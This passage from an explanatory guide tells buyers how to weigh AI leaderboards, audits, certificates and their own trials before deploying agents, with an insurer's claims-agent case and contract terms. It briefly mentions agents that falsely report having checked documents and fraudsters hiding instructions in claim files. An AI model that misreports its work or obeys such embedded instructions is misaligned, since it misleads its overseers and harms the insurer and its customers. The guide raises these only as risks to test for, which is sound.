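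The accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. According to Desai, developers are to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check whether the controls work. Internal teams are to deal with the risks they identify, and an independent committee of the board is to oversee the findings and the company's response.

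The accord doesn't specify who may be an auditor or what independence requires, and it gives no rules for handling conflicts of interest. The Illinois Act fills some of these gaps with its bans on financial interests and on fees that depend on the result, but it is nearly as vague about competence, requiring "demonstrated competence" without specifying who judges it. The accord also gives customers nothing to enforce. A signatory that hired no auditor would have broken a promise but not necessarily a law, unless a regulator treated the promise as deceptive advertising.

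### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires an employer that screens candidates with an automated tool to have had the tool audited for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, and the employer must post a summary online and notify candidates. The law sets no pass mark, so a tool could select men twice as often as women and still satisfy it, although the employer might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

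For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. So an outsider can't tell whether the other employers were exempt or ignoring the law, hence the "null" in the title.

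In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% didn't reach the right department.

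Illinois has avoided the worst of these problems. Its thresholds for computing power and revenue are easier to apply than a judgement about how much a tool assists a recruiter, and it will publish a list of the large developers that have filed the yearly disclosure the Act requires. The list will be so short that a journalist could check in an afternoon whether each company has posted an audit report. It will be much harder to tell whether the audits were any good. New York City needed a second set of auditors to find that out, and the Illinois Act doesn't provide for one.

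## What a buyer should require

A software contract can leave the buyer with most of the losses from a failure, so the buyer should examine the vendor's evidence before signing. How closely depends on the decision. A buyer can choose six chatbots to try without an auditor's report, but shouldn't let an agent pay out money because of its Arena ranking.

### Three levels of reliance

A buyer may be shortlisting a model, approving a product for low-risk use, or relying on one where failure could cause serious harm. The table shows what each kind of evidence can contribute to these decisions.

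| Decision | Leaderboard score | Certificate or audit | What the buyer has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shortlisting** | Enough to pick candidates, ignoring small gaps | Seldom worth the time | A few of its own tasks |
| **Low-risk use** | Some evidence that the model suits this kind of work | Evidence that the vendor handles data and access properly | A few hundred of its own tasks, and a person who sees the output |
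| **Possible serious harm** | Mainly a warning, if the score is bad | A reason to go on to testing, if the scope covers the product | Large tests on its own cases, limits on what the system can do, and contract terms |

A use is low-risk if mistakes do little harm, somebody notices them soon and staff can undo them. An agent that drafts replies for staff to edit is usually low-risk, but the same agent sending the replies itself may not be. A buyer should therefore assign a risk level to each use rather than to the product. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that a model's use and who gets access to it are among the factors that complicate evaluation.

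The way a system is used also changes over time. Staff who have approved 400 drafts in a row without finding a mistake will ask why they still have to click "approve", and a manager may switch the step off without realizing that this is a new decision. The evidence that justified using the system with human approval may not be enough to justify using it without.

### Questions about a leaderboard score

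The third column of the next table lists answers that should lead the buyer to ignore the score. Such an answer needn't rule out the product, since better evidence may support it.

| Require | Reason | Disqualifying answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact version and date** | A score covers one version in one configuration | "It's from the same model family" |
| **Sample size and interval** | A small lead may be luck | A rank with no count of votes or trials |
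| **Definition of failure** | Different rankings count different acts | Nobody can name an act that would have counted |
| **Rules on private tests and withdrawn scores** | The best of many attempts is partly luck | The developer tested several variants and won't say how many |
| **Sample transcripts** | The buyer can see whether the tasks and labels make sense | None, even under a confidentiality agreement |
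| **A repeat on the buyer's own tasks** | The published tasks may be nothing like the buyer's | The vendor won't allow a trial |

For an Arena rank, a buyer can look up the first two items on the site. Arena's preference votes have no definition of failure, so a rank based on them can only help a buyer make a shortlist. The number of private variants is harder to find because Arena doesn't publish it, and a vendor that builds on another company's model may not know it either. A buyer should therefore ignore scores from launch week and wait for votes cast after the release.

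A buyer can catch a badly labelled test by checking 20 random transcripts. If the evaluator mislabelled one run in four, the buyer has about a 99.7% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.75^20). If the evaluator mislabelled only one in 20, the chance is still 64%. The buyer should ask for passes as well as failures, since mislabelling a failure as a pass is the more dangerous mistake.

Repeating the test matters most. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and adds that it is hard to predict how people will use a system. A buyer is better placed than any outside evaluator to predict this use, because it knows its customers and what it wants the system for. Rumman Chowdhury, who spoke up for outside evaluators at the 2024 workshop,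 says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that selling the same product to people under 18 instead of adults "will completely change the game", and that evaluators need a lot of knowledge of the field as well as of AI.

### Questions about an audit or certificate

| Require | Reason | Disqualifying answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The full report** | A verdict without its evidence is impossible to check | Only a badge or a press release |
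| **Criteria** | The result means only that the subject met them | "Industry best practice", with no document named |
| **Scope and exclusions** | The main risk may lie outside | The product, or the team that builds it, is out of scope |
| **Access given** | Examiners can't report what they couldn't see | The vendor picked every record the examiner saw |
| **Exceptions found** | They show what the examiner looked at and what is still wrong | A fault that affects the buyer's use, with no date for a repair |
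| **Expiry** | Products and attacks change | The certificate has lapsed, or the vendor missed its last retest |
| **The auditor's competence** | Auditing procedures and testing models are different skills | Nobody who judged the system's behaviour had tested an AI system before |
| **Payments and conflicts** | A dependent examiner may be lenient | The fee depended on the result, or the firm designed what it examined |
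| **Entry in the accreditation body's register** | Anyone can copy a logo | The register doesn't list the certifier for this standard |

People who sell or study assurance support most of these items. Desai says executives need to know who did the assessment, whether they had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. Bogen wants assessors to disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined.

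A buyer should require the full report first, because they need it to answer most of the other questions. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Shlegeris warns of "evidence-laundering", in which a developer benefits from an outsider's favourable verdict without showing anyone the facts behind it. A vendor may have good reasons to keep parts of a report secret, but it can usually let a serious customer read the report under a confidentiality agreement.

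*Expected AI Expertise for External Assessors* is a reasonable model for judging assessors' competence. In it, HITRUST, an American organisation that runs a security certification scheme, asks for knowledge of AI technology, cybersecurity, risk management and regulation. HITRUST accepts that no single assessor may have all of this and applies the test to the team. A buyer can do the same by asking for a list of who did which part of the work. The buyer can also ask whether anyone has checked that the assessment method finds faults. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes empirical evidence of effectiveness among its five requirements for such a method. Few schemes are likely to have this evidence yet, so its absence is a reason for caution but shouldn't rule a scheme out.

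A buyer can't rule out every audit paid for by the vendor, because almost none would be left. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims "still rely entirely on" evaluations by the companies or by assessors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, given the tests that the UK's AI Security Institute and independent benchmark builders run, but it fairly describes the certificates on a sales page. Many assessors are small, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out, so it is more useful to ask what share of the assessor's income comes from the vendor. A third is far more worrying than 1%. Even if the answer to every question is reassuring, a report with no exceptions adds little information when the assessor passes nearly everyone.

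A buyer can check a certifier's accreditation in minutes. Accreditation bodies such as ANAB publish lists of the certifiers they have accredited and the standards each accreditation covers. For a SOC 2 report, the nearest equivalent is the state's record of the accountant's licence. For AIUC-1, a buyer can confirm that the certificate exists but has to rely on AIUC for assurance about the auditors.

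Vendors will refuse some of this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (2025) found that many organisations have trouble getting the information they need for their impact assessments from AI developers and providers. Buyers can also use the auditors' rule of adverse inference. If a vendor won't say what an audit excluded and gives no good reason, the buyer should assume that the audit excluded the part the buyer cares about.

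### Two checks on these lists

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, says third-party assessment needs eight factors to be effective. It wrote them for policymakers designing a whole assessment system rather than for buyers choosing one product. But its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) opens with three ways such a system can go wrong, and a buyer's list of requirements can fail in the same ways.

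Assessors may overlook the most consequential mechanisms of risk. The questions about scope, exclusions and access address this fairly well, provided the buyer knows what those mechanisms are in its own case. Assessors may also neglect the harms that affect people most. The tables address this poorly because a buyer naturally asks about its own losses. The buyer can partly correct this by defining failure to include harm to people who never see the contract, such as a tenant whose application an agent wrongly rejects. Finally, assessment may protect AI companies more than people. The post's example is New York City's hiring-tool law, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change much of what employers do. Full reports and disclosed conflicts of interest help a little, but one customer can't fix the market for assessments.

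In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies in memo M-25-22 to test AI products before buying them, where practicable. The memo also tells them to write contracts that let them keep monitoring performance and risk, and to seek notice before a vendor adds new AI features. These instructions match the last row of the leaderboard table and most of the contract terms below. A public buyer could use both the memo and the audit table, since the memo mainly covers what an agency can test and control itself and the table helps a buyer weigh what somebody else has tested.

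### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each trial. Its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

If an agent completes n trials without a failure, a buyer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. An agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that clean run. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials (the exact figure is 2,995). Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p, using the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p.

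The last column of the table applies the rule to a company that would give the agent 50,000 cases a year.

| Clean trials | Failure rate is below about | Failures a year that the test can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | up to 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | up to 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | up to 5 |

A vendor's demonstration with 30 successful examples is therefore compatible with thousands of failures a year.

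The rule holds only if the trials are independent and representative of the work, and vendors' tests often break these conditions. For example, 3,000 rewordings of 50 cases count as far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. Even a representative sample can contain few of the cases that matter. If 2% of a company's cases are fraudulent, 3,000 random cases include about 60 fraudulent ones, and a test with no failures shows only that the failure rate on fraud is below about 5% (3/60). The buyer should test rare, expensive cases separately. No sample of past cases represents an attacker who keeps trying new tricks, so the rule doesn't bound the success rate of attacks.

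One failure doesn't have to end the test. With exactly one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the buyer would need about 4,700 trials to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. The buyer should decide beforehand how many trials it will accept, because a buyer who keeps extending the test until the result looks good will approve too many bad agents. If the vendor repairs the fault, the agent has changed and the buyer should restart the count.

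Requiring 3,000 trials without a failure can also reject good products. An agent that fails once in 2,000 cases meets the target of one in 1,000 but has only about a 22% chance of passing (0.9995^3,000). To have a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate of about one in 58,000. Buyers who can afford more trials should therefore run them and allow a few failures. Other buyers should consider limiting the loss from each failure, for example by capping the payments an agent can make, since that works whatever the failure rate is.

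### An insurer buys a claims-handling agent

An insurer receives 50,000 home-insurance claims a year. A vendor offers an agent that reads the claim form, photographs and receipts, then pays the claim, refuses it or passes it to staff. The agent could pay up to $5,000 without approval. Failure could cause serious harm to the insurer if the agent pays fraudsters, and to customers if it refuses valid claims.

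The first of four pieces of evidence in the vendor's sales deck is that the agent's underlying model ranks fourth on Arena. This suggests that people like the model's answers, which may be relevant to the letters the agent writes. It doesn't show that the agent can read a policy or spot a forged receipt, or that its letters are correct. The insurer should ask which leaderboard and model version the rank refers to, and whether the agent uses that version. Whatever the answers, the rank is useful only for deciding whether to shortlist the agent.

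The second is a score of 11% on CheatBench, where lower is better. This is more relevant, since the insurer doesn't want an agent that takes shortcuts. But the score is for a model running in CheatBench's own set-up, different safety benchmarks rank models differently, and none of the tasks involved a claims file. The insurer should ask for the results by category and for the instructions given to the model. It can then run its own test by removing the surveyor's report from 300 old files. A dishonest agent might write that it had checked the report instead of saying that it was missing.

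The third is an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The insurer should first check who holds it, because vendors sometimes show a certificate that belongs to the company that made the model. A certificate held by the vendor itself is evidence of orderly procedures, but it does not show whether this agent works. The standard requires a certified company to assess the impact of its AI systems on people and to keep a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it has adopted and justifies any it has left out. The insurer should ask for both documents. It would learn a good deal about how the vendor thinks if the impact assessment never mentioned wrongly refused claims.

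The AIUC-1 certificate is the most relevant to a buyer's decision because it covers an agent's behaviour. BSI, a British certification body, promises on its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page to help show that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". But that phrase covers both drafting a memo and refusing an insurance claim for a burnt-down house, where a mistake could do far more harm.

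The insurer should first check the public registry to see which product a listing covers. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* covers a sales-coaching product built partly for the insurance industry, so a claims agent from the same company would need its own assessment. The insurer should then ask which controls the auditor examined. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a sales listing for AIUC-1 support services, the standard has 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, so two certificate holders may have had rather different audits.

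The insurer should also ask how many of the technical tests resembled its own risks. Suppose AIUC ran 900 tests and 150 of them concerned instructions hidden in documents, which is how a fraudster would attack a claims agent. If real attacks resembled those tests, an agent that passed all 150 could still have a failure rate as high as 2% (3/150). The insurer should also allow for the scheme's weaker oversight. *AIUC-1*, an entry on arc42's software-quality site, cautions that the scheme is a commercial initiative by one small company.

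After all four, the insurer still doesn't know how often the agent handles a claim wrongly. It can find out by running the agent on closed claims from its own archive, without letting the agent pay anyone. It could use, for example, 3,000 claims chosen at random and another 300 that its investigators proved fraudulent. Experienced staff would then review every decision that differs from the original, because the original may have been wrong.

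Suppose the agent makes no wrongful payment in the random sample but pays four of the 300 fraudulent claims. Its measured failure rate on fraud is about 1.3%, but a true rate of 3% is still plausible. If the insurer receives 1,000 fraudulent claims a year, averaging $4,000 each, the agent would pay fraudsters about $53,000 a year, and possibly $120,000. The loss could be higher, because the archive contains only the frauds that investigators caught, and fraudsters will learn what the agent misses.

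The insurer might reasonably buy the agent on these results, but with a payment limit of $1,000 instead of $5,000 and a rule that staff decide every refusal. Staff review matters because people the agent wrongly refuses may give up, and the insurer would never hear of the mistake. The insurer can loosen both restrictions after some months of live results.

### What to put in the contract

The insurer's test covers the agent as it was in the month of testing, and a new model or tool can invalidate the result. Ho, Martin and Tagal argue in *The Law of Evaluation* (2026) that governance should rest on ongoing evaluation with a legal basis. For a private buyer, the obvious legal basis is the contract. The periods and amounts below are starting points for negotiation.

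The vendor should give 30 days' written notice before it changes the model version, the instructions, the tools, the permissions or a safeguard. Urgent security repairs can't wait that long, so the contract can require notice of them within one working day. If the vendor says its model developer gives it no warning of changes, it should commit to a fixed version where the developer offers one, and pass on any notice it does receive within two days. The buyer should also have the right to stay on the old version until it has finished its own tests.

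The contract should let the buyer rerun its test set after each such change and at least once a quarter, with the vendor providing free access. The buyer should keep the cases secret, since a vendor who has seen them can tune the agent to pass. The contract also has to specify what happens after a bad result. Bogen told an interviewer in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). She was talking about policy, but a buyer already has some of those tools. The contract can set a failure rate above which the buyer may suspend the agent and stop paying, and a later date on which it may leave without a penalty.

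An incident clause should define "incident", or the vendor will decide what counts. A workable definition covers any action the customer hadn't authorised, any disclosure of data to the wrong person, and any false claim by the agent to have done something. The vendor should report an incident within 72 hours, keep the logs for at least a year and let the customer read those that concern it. The clause should also cover incidents at other customers with the same cause, so that each customer doesn't have to discover the same fault for itself. The vendor can describe these incidents without naming the customers.

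The vendor should also tell the buyer within five working days if a certifier suspends, narrows or withdraws a certificate that the vendor used to win the contract. If the vendor breaks its duties on notice or incidents, the usual cap on damages shouldn't apply, or should be several times higher, because the vendor can prevent these breaches more easily than it may be able to prevent a model's mistakes.

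### What smaller buyers can afford

If a staff member takes five minutes to check each trial, 3,000 trials take 250 hours. At $40 an hour, that costs $10,000, not including the work of collecting the cases. Checking 300 trials costs about $1,000.

For many small companies, the cheaper test is the right one. A shop that handles 2,000 refund requests a year, averaging $40, loses $800 a year if its agent wrongly grants 1% of them. Spending another $9,000 to show that the rate is below 0.1% could save the shop at most $720 a year. It would do better to run 300 trials, stop the agent from refunding more than $100 without approval, and review a sample of refunds every Friday.

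The free checks are worth doing for a buyer of any size. In an afternoon, a buyer can look up the certificate and the certifier, read the scope, check that the version number matches the leaderboard entry, and see whether the vendor publishes a way to report flaws. A small customer probably can't negotiate the contract, but it can compare vendors' standard terms and prefer a vendor that announces model changes in advance.

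Small buyers can also share the cost. Twenty estate agencies that want the same kind of AI letting agent could each pay $500 through their trade association for one set of 3,000 trials. The Future of Privacy Forum found that some organisations already use one assessment for several comparable uses, although it is unclear when uses are similar enough. Agencies are good candidates for a shared test if their AI agents have the same version, tools and permissions and deal with similar customers. A member that gives its AI agent access to the deposit account needs a separate test.

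Desai warns that if smaller developers can't afford an assessment, there will be gaps across the market, and a buyer who insists on every certificate may be left with only large vendors. For a low-risk use, an uncertified small vendor that allows a full trial, answers questions about its failures and accepts the notice terms may be a better choice than a certified vendor that does none of these things.
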